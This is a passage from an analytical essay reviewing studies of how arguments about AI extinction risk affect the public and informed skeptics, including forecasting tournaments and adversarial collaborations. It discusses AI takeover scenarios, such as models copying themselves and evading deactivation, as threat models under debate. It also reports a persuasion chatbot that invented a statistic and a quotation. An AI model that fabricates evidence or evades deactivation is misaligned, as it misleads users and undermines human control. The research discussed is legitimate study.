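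The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that people respond more to news outlets they trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But trust in Time can't explain why one of its articles had almost three times the effect of the other, and a Fox News video raised estimates about as much as The Economist did. There were only seven items, and they also differed in length, speaker and argument, so the results can't show which difference mattered. Readers also disagreed about why the CNN report in the first study had an especially large effect. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius, and another pointed out that most of the video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat.

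*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a study by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, had a stronger design. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. People then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Because the groups were random, she could compare their ratings without asking anyone for an estimate beforehand.

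The frightening article raised the risk ratings most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, and 9% of them called it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But people also found this article less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, apparently because readers thought regulation would be more effective, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

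Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She used only one article for each emotional tone, so other differences between the articles may explain some of the results. She asked her questions right after the reading. Lightspeed Grants funded her work. Still, her study had a control group, so it provides better evidence than the Observatory's studies do that reading about AI risk can raise people's sense of danger, at least briefly.

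An experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) suggests that such a change need not include the central claim of the early case. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks", changes what people believe about it. The researchers found little sign that it does among 718 Americans who read neutral texts. To check that reading could change opinions in one session, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of published warnings about catastrophe. That group had 97 readers after the researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test.

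These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't, and the data on safety testing were 37 times as likely. The result was inconclusive on whether people would lose control of AI.

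Hou and colleagues measured how much the Doomsday readers' answers changed but did not subtract the change among readers of the neutral texts. For safety testing and loss of control, they also asked different questions before and after the reading, in a fixed order. If the later questions about testing were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The result about AI's effect on society is more reliable because everyone answered the same question twice. The Doomsday packet clearly made people gloomier about AI, but it may not have convinced them that people could lose control of it.

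### Belief, priority and action

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

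Some of these voters may not care, as the headline says, but others may think that extinction is a long way off, that no politician can prevent it or, like Aaronson in 2008, that nobody knows how to prepare for it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages would move people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the best and worst of four randomly chosen messages. A message got a positive score if people picked it as best more often than as worst.

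Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The study did not include a control message, measure people's beliefs before and after, or follow up to see whether they acted.

Trippenbach and colleagues described the question in two ways. In one passage, people chose the message they found most compelling. In another, the aim was to find the messages that would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The answers to these questions can differ. A parent may be convinced that AI could cause extinction but think a petition about it is pointless, and still readily sign one about chatbots and children. Another person may doubt that AI will take many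 jobs but want the government to prepare in case it does. Someone's choice of the message most likely to make them act depends on what they already care about and what they think a petition can achieve, as well as on whether they believe the message.

The method also produces only relative scores. If all 18 messages were persuasive, one theme would still come last. Because each theme had only three messages, a single bad one could lower the theme's score a lot. Mental health did poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst.

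In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that did best in the test may therefore not be the one that would get people to contact a representative.

The researchers, who came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, also had a stated aim of mobilising the public to demand rules for AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* presents the work as advice on how to do this. The researchers take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last. But the test results favoured the strategy they were arguing for, which is to win support through worries about jobs and children and use it to pass rules that would also reduce catastrophic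 risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues thought the existential risk message did poorly partly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admitted that they had no direct experimental evidence that these ideas apply to AI. The Oxford experiment gives some reason to doubt the first explanation, because people who read the frightening article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and discuss the subject. The second explanation doesn't fit the best-informed skeptics. Thorstad understood exponential growth and argued that AI's intelligence would probably not keep growing that way.

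### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some skeptics object to talk of extinction because it may draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues had examined the logic of this argument, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. People read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

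The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they thought those harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

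Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would seem significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall in the second experiment was just short of the usual threshold for significance. Because the samples were large and the experiments were repeated, this is some of the most reliable evidence about how messages about AI risk affect the public.

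Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or misinformation, but it answers only part of the objection. People can rate every danger highly at once, while parliaments and newspapers have limited time and space. Horgan and Cegłowski worried about where talent, money and attention would go, and ratings from people who have just read five headlines can't settle that. The experiments also didn't show whether months of such headlines would have a different effect.

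### Making a distant danger feel close

If people neglect distant dangers because they can't picture them, a story about how such a danger would affect their own lives might help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write one. The system asks about a person's circumstances, invents an event that affects them and suggests short continuations as they write. Neither of the two experiments was about AI risk. In the first, with 1,007 Americans, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

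Each experiment had two control groups. One read an expert-written story on the same topic, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second control shows how much of the effect comes just from an enjoyable writing exercise with an AI.

In both of Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, the system made the danger feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, and closer than unrelated writing did, by 0.80 and 0.90. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. An effect of half a standard deviation would move an average person above about 69% of the control group.

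Its effects on policy views were much less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, the effects were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. But they had also replaced two policy questions with seven more detailed ones, which may explain some of the difference.

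A person can evidently feel much closer to a problem without changing their mind about what to do. Feeling close to a danger also isn't a good reason to think it will happen. A vivid story about losing control of AI might have the same effect whether the real probability was 50% or one in a million. Skeptics who distrusted the early arguments because they resembled science fiction could reasonably object to being persuaded this way.

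### The chatbot and the outreach pilot

Supporters of the early case have also tested arguments more informally. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. Wilson concluded that it is easy to influence opinion about AI risk.

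The study can't support that conclusion. Twenty of the participants were friends and family, who knew what Wilson hoped to find. There was no control group, and nobody stated a view before reading. People only reported afterwards whether the text had changed their concern. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", one was "less" and one was "no change". If everyone had answered at random, about 60% would have reported more concern.

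Wilson also called the effect on concern moderate, based on Cohen's *f*, but in this analysis that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading them changed people. Those differences were small enough to be due to chance. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average, and an explanation of instrumental convergence, which Wilson had found effective in conversations with doubters, had the lowest. The text about expert opinion came second, although a similar argument came last in AI Impacts' poll. Both results could be right, since someone who puts the risk at 20% may lower that estimate after learning that experts put it at 5%, and still become more worried.

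Another project is a chatbot that argues that AI could kill everyone. Visitors type in an objection and can then rate how much the reply changed their minds, up to "completely". Unlike a printed text, the chatbot can answer the objection a person actually has. But visitors choose whether to use it and whether to leave a rating, so people who dislike the reply may leave without rating it. A low rating is ambiguous, because at least one person who was already convinced gave a zero. The project also has no comparison group. The ratings show that some people liked the answers, but they don't measure how many doubters the chatbot persuaded. A critic also found that it had invented a statistic and a quotation.

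### Whether the results apply to informed skeptics

Ashkinaze and colleagues' first experiment suggests that these results may not apply to informed skeptics. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personalised story raised support for that funding by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. Among everyone else, the effect was close to zero. This fits the Harvard talk, where people who knew the arguments well changed less than newcomers, and Field's small reading test, where no text clearly changed AI experts' views.

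Familiarity with a subject doesn't always keep people from changing their minds. In the satellite experiment, the story also changed the views of people who rated their own knowledge of the subject at least 3 out of 7. That threshold is far below the knowledge of someone who has read a book on the subject and debated it with its author.

A skeptic such as Hanson already knows what a short text would tell him, so an advocate who wanted to change his mind would have to answer his specific reasons for expecting slow and widely shared progress. None of AI Impacts' ten arguments addresses those reasons. The argument from speed, for instance, assumes that advances in AI will produce very rapid changes.

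A text's effect also depends on the reader's starting estimate. Most of the public participants began with fairly high estimates, so a text that lowered them, such as one reporting expert opinion, might raise a skeptic's. A text that raised the public's estimates could also lower a skeptic's if the skeptic noticed a mistake that a newcomer missed. The size of an effect on the public therefore can't be used to predict the size or even the direction of the effect on skeptics.

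The designs of these experiments are more useful than their results for studying informed skeptics. Researchers could adapt the design of *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI affect belief in conspiracy theories. Participants first rated their belief and said how much they had already heard of the arguments against it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a three-round conversation with an AI, a single message that addressed their own reasons, or a conversation about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again.

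Researchers could recruit people who know the early arguments for AI risk but consider the risk unlikely, record each person's main objection, and randomly assign them to hear the best available reply or have a neutral conversation. They could then ask, immediately and some months later, whether each person still held the objection and what their risk estimate was. Comparing the two groups would show which objections persisted despite the reply, and whether giving up an objection changed a person's risk estimate.

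## Months of structured argument between forecasters and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran two long projects on these arguments. In 2022 it had superforecasters and experts argue about dangers to humanity for several months, and in 2023 it had 22 people argue about AI alone for eight weeks. Advocates can always say that a skeptic who watched an hour of video or read a short text never really heard the case, but that is harder to say about the people in these projects.

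### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before the release of ChatGPT. It had 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of superforecasters or teams of experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts as well as written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, because in an ordinary contest someone with a good argument does best by keeping it secret. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, so on distant questions the Institute scored people on how well they predicted one another's answers.

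In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much.

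Rosenberg and colleagues collected several explanations from readers of the results for why the superforecasters weren't persuaded. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, might not be enough even for a smart person. Peter McCluskey, who took part, thought people underrated AI. He admitted he had mostly forgotten that smart people could see recent progress as hype, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird recalled that discussion within the teams dwindled. If these critics were right, better advocates with more time might still have changed the superforecasters' minds.

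### Eight weeks on AI alone

The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose eleven skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. It then looked for eleven concerned people who would probably put it above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

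The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who advocates taking AI risk seriously, and they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. Between calls, they argued on a private forum. The concerned group had no equivalent reading list, so the project is a better test of whether skeptics lacked exposure to the other side's case than of whether concerned participants did.

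The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Skeptics, before | Skeptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Each group's median moved towards the other's by a fifth of its value. But the skeptics' mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed a number only to correct a typo. In the concerned group, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

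Most of the six didn't credit the skeptics for their change in view. Three said that politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to leave survivors, and one gave no reason. The study had no control group of concerned people who followed the news without talking to skeptics, but these explanations suggest that such a group would have moved in the same direction.

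The Institute also defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A future in which machines permanently took control but left most people alive would not count, although it would under the broader definition that advocates such as Carlsmith had in mind. The skeptics' 0.12% therefore covers only some of the dangers described in the early case. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%.

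### The reasons each side gave

At the end, participants wrote down what they considered the best arguments on each side. Their answers, together with comments from the forum, show where they disagreed:

| Subject | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Many things would have to go right for people to survive |
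| Kind of evidence | Theories without real examples deserve little weight | Past cases are a poor guide to something so new |
| The machine's goals | Only a few possible goals would lead it to kill everyone | Most goals give it reason to take resources and remove threats |
| Human responses | People will probably control AI, as they have controlled other dangers | Nobody knows how to align it, and competition rewards carelessness |
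| Means | Killing every last person is extremely hard | An AI could act through people and computers, without robots |
| Timing | Machines that dangerous will probably not exist by 2100 | Progress is already fast, and AI will speed it up |

The skeptics could state the concerned group's main arguments, including instrumental convergence, and the concerned group could state the skeptics' main arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues took this as evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. It is good evidence that both sides knew which arguments were being made, but people can summarise an argument in a sentence without understanding it well enough to answer the best reply to it. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them.

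One objection persisted through weeks of discussion. Blake, a skeptic (all names are aliases), asked who in their right mind would hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Blake argued that people kill the ones in their kitchens and ignore the rest, and that a superior machine might treat us the same way. Concerned participants answered that a machine might destroy people as a side effect of using the planet's energy and materials, or might first make sure that nobody could fight back.

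The choice of cockroaches favors the objection, because they are small, live almost everywhere and compete little with people. Many large mammals, which competed with people for land and were worth hunting, are extinct. But the example does separate the claim that a machine would take power away from people from the claim that it would kill them all, which advocates often treat as the same. A machine may have good reason to take power and still have no reason to track down the last survivors. The objection is therefore a strong argument against literal extinction but does little to answer the concern that people could permanently lose control.

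### How a crux should move an estimate

The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate. The Institute wanted questions whose answers would be known by 2030, so that people could learn something well before 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions and made forecasts on the most promising. For each of these, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely catastrophe would be if it were.

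The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question comes close to testing Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, although a model could have these abilities without any tendency to use them.

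Yael, a concerned participant, gave a 22.9% chance of catastrophe and a 31.5% chance that the answer would be yes. A yes would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5%. These numbers determine what a no must do, because the two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the present one:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

A no should therefore lower Yael's estimate to 19.4%. If Yael expected, on average, to be more worried in 2030, it would make sense to be more worried now.

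Blake, who started at 0.20%, gave the question a 15% chance of a yes. Blake's estimate would become 0.22% after a yes and 0.196% after a no. The two began 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19.2. The Institute combined their forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, of 1.2 points or 5%, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

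Even this small convergence depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about the answer. If both had given a 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. The gap narrows because Blake thinks a yes is less likely, and a no would lower Yael's estimate. So the best crux that 22 people found in two months would narrow the gap mostly by reassuring the worried side.

Someone with a very low estimate can't expect it to move far. A person at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise the estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median skeptic gave the METR question only a 1% chance of resolving yes, but would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if it did. These skeptics could be persuaded, but they wanted to see a machine do some of what the theory predicted.

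Other much-debated questions mattered little. Neither faster economic growth by 2030 nor a law requiring tests of AI systems would have changed the typical estimate on either side. Participants disagreed even about the direction of some effects. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Those who would be more worried thought such growth would show how powerful AI had become, while some of the others thought it would show that people could control AI.

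For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. One skeptic, called Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so it would depend on why they had changed their minds. This is reasonable, but it means that an expert's endorsement, which advocates often use to win over outsiders, is almost useless for persuading a skeptic who has already rejected the expert's reasoning.

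All these conditional estimates are shaky, and people may not know what would change their minds until it happens. In a quick forecast, the median concerned participant said two deadly AI incidents of increasing size would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour on nearly the same question, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also often said new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet several then lowered them because of political attention to AI.

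### Different dates and different disasters

The two groups agreed on the first premise of the early case. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. These skeptics therefore did not share one of the main early reasons for calm, the belief that human-level AI was very far off. Aaronson, for example, thought in 2008 that it might take thousands of years.

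The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450. Three skeptics said never. In follow-up interviews and written comments, skeptics said that the last few percent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots would lag behind software, or that governments and high costs would keep powerful systems from spreading.

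One participant suggested asking about bad outcomes other than extinction and about a longer period. The resulting survey counted extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. These are the median chances that AI would cause at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned participants | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
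| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The figures for each period don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. Over a thousand years, the groups nearly agree. Rosenberg and colleagues took this as substantial evidence that the disagreement is partly about timing.

How much of the gap this explains depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. On the original question, the concerned group's median was more than 150 times the skeptics' median. Counting the milder disasters before 2100 reduces the ratio to about five, and also extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. By this measure, most of the gap comes from disagreement about whether a disaster would kill everyone. In percentage points, counting milder disasters widens the gap from about 20 points to 27, and only the longer period narrows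 it, to 10.

The agreement over a thousand years may also be partly superficial. Two people can both give a 30% chance to "at least one bad outcome" while one imagines extinction and the other imagines centuries of misery. For outcomes before 2100, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. But the skeptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would make most people's lives much worse, compared with 2% for the concerned group.

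Many skeptics considered their own estimates alarming. One skeptic, Gus, called a 1% risk high, and another said that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. Skeptics who think this way disagree with the worried experts about the probability but still think the problem deserves attention.

### Who has to prove what

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within 77 years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines much more intelligent than themselves.

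This reflects a choice of base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. If humanity has survived for 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, the rule from Yudkowsky's coin example gives it about a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying out in the next century, or 0.03%. Several skeptics reached similar estimates. But one can also start from the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after people arrived, which suggests that living beside a more intelligent species is very dangerous. Past cases alone can't settle which base rate applies to AI.

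The record of 3,000 centuries is a weak guide because almost all of them contained no technology capable of killing everyone. The comparison with large mammals treats a machine that people design as if it were a rival species that evolved independently. A careful forecaster would give some weight to each, and even a small weight on the second would bring the estimate well above 0.03%. For example, a 1% chance that the mammal comparison is apt, with a 50% chance of extinction if it is, would alone contribute half a percentage point.

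Where people placed the burden of proof also affected how they reasoned about the risk. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that skeptics listed the events that extinction would require and multiplied their probabilities, while the concerned group did the same for survival. The skeptics assumed humanity would survive unless something went wrong, and the concerned group assumed disaster would happen unless people prevented it.

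Blake thought that theories usually fail when they meet reality unless they rest on something as solid as mathematics. This is a sound rule for most forecasts, and nobody at the time could point to a machine that had seized power. But applied strictly, the rule would prevent anyone from foreseeing a danger that has no precedent and gives no warning. Wesley, a concerned participant, answered that the case was simple. People were trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seemed to be making progress, and they didn't know how to control what it would want.

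### Why neither side gave way

One explanation is that the skeptics clung to their base rates. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, just after GPT-4 came out, and as a group hardly changed their estimates. They accepted that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, but their estimate of catastrophe suggests that they saw it as little more dangerous than the ordinary course of history. An advocate could reasonably suspect that no argument would have persuaded them, since they distrusted arguments of this kind in general.

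But the concerned participants were hardly neutral. The Institute chose them because it expected them to give high estimates, and it found many of them through a funder and a movement that treat AI risk as a priority. Some worked on AI safety and could have lost their careers, friends and sense of purpose if they had decided that the danger was tiny. Blake complained that they spent too much time among people who agreed with them. The three who lowered their estimates because of politics could do so without conceding any of the skeptics' arguments.

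The same suspicion applies to the skeptics, whom the Institute also chose for their estimates. Superforecasters have reputations to protect too, which they earned partly by not getting carried away by dramatic predictions. Choosing people from both ends of the range and leaving out the middle makes convergence less likely, because anyone the familiar arguments could easily persuade may have already changed their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues raised social incentives and personality differences as possible explanations but didn't measure either, so nobody can say how much they mattered.

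Both sides may also have behaved sensibly. Participants exchanged arguments that most of them could have read elsewhere, and they learned little new about how AI would behave. Even strong evidence can leave people far apart when they start far apart. Suppose both groups learned something ten times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. An estimate of 0.1% should rise to about 1%, but an estimate of 25% should rise to 77%. Both groups would have responded correctly, and the gap between them would have tripled.

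The project makes it hard to blame the disagreement on a lack of time. With eleven people on each side, the Institute could have missed a modest effect, so the project doesn't show that argument never works. It also doesn't show what longer contact would do. Someone can always say that a skeptic hasn't heard enough, but after 80 hours with the other side's experts on call, they need some evidence for that claim.

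### How their forecasts of AI have turned out

By mid-2025, the world had answered 38 of the tournament's questions. Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the average chances they had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's scoring:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
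| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal had been 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The same improvement in language models led to all four errors, so they count as one mistake, but it was a large one about the question in dispute.

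Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected green technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, and those forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. Two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue, produced better forecasts than the typical individual in either group. The skeptics' habit of starting from the past was therefore a good one in general, but it made them less accurate than the experts on AI.

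Later forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened, drawing partly on the Institute's forecasting panel. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

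AI experts outside the panel made larger mistakes. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd had a stake in the comparison, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he included his own failures, such as his prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 94% by September. He also noted that most forecasters had rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

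Whether this record should make a skeptic more worried depends on the skeptic's reasons. Suppose one person gave a 5% chance that vastly superhuman AI would arrive well before 2100 and a 2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.1%. If faster progress raises the first number to 50%, the total should rise to 1%. Another person might have reached nearly the same total by giving a 90% chance of early arrival and a 0.11% chance of catastrophe after it. Faster progress gives the second person almost no reason to change, because the low estimate came from doubts that machines would have dangerous goals or be able to kill everyone.

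Some of the skeptics' reasons in the adversarial collaboration depended on timing, and others did not. One skeptic, James, said his view would be substantially different if the question covered the next few centuries, because it would take time for advanced AI to appear, go wrong and kill everybody. What has happened in AI since 2022 weakens that argument. It doesn't affect the claim that killing every last person is extremely hard, and it doesn't directly show whether people will keep AI under control.

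In 2023, both groups already treated mathematical ability as a poor guide to whether AI would kill people. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. The skeptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group thought catastrophe would be slightly less likely if AI succeeded, at 20% instead of 24%.

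The most accurate forecasters in the tournament also disagreed about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk. The analysis covered only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so it could have missed a weak correlation. Still, the record so far does not show whose extinction estimates deserve the most trust.

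Neither group seems to have newer published estimates of extinction risk, so it isn't known whether the surprises since 2022 have changed the skeptics' minds. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also forecast whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%.

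## Changes of mind since 2022: personal accounts and opinion polls

Several well-known doubters have publicly explained how their views of AI risk changed, or why they didn't. Most had known the early case for years, so their accounts are evidence, which experiments with short texts can't provide, about whether a better argument or the behaviour of real AI systems does more to change an informed skeptic's mind.

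### Aaronson and the news

Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI could plausibly take thousands of years. He wrote in December 2023 that he had changed his mind by the pandemic, when he could see from the evidence that a revolution in AI was close, and that he had then taken a job at OpenAI to work on safety.

Aaronson didn't think a better argument could have convinced him sooner. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a key to AI. Instead, engineers made neural networks larger and the networks kept improving, which neither man had foreseen. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that should have led him to predict this. One reader told him that he had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. Aaronson did find one mistake in his reasoning. He had placed the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change, and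 so had used his ignorance as a reason to assume that things would stay much the same.

At that point he was still far from Yudkowsky on the danger itself. He had given about a 2% chance to the classic disaster, in which a superintelligence pursuing a goal such as making paperclips kills everyone. His method was half a joke. He took the figure his friends among Yudkowsky's followers might consider sane, 50%, and the figure all his other friends might, 0.1%, and calculated their geometric mean:

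√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

An ordinary average of the same two numbers would have been 25%, so readers can learn little about AI from the estimate. He gave a much higher but unspecified chance to a catastrophe in which AI plays some part, because he expected AI to be involved in nearly everything.

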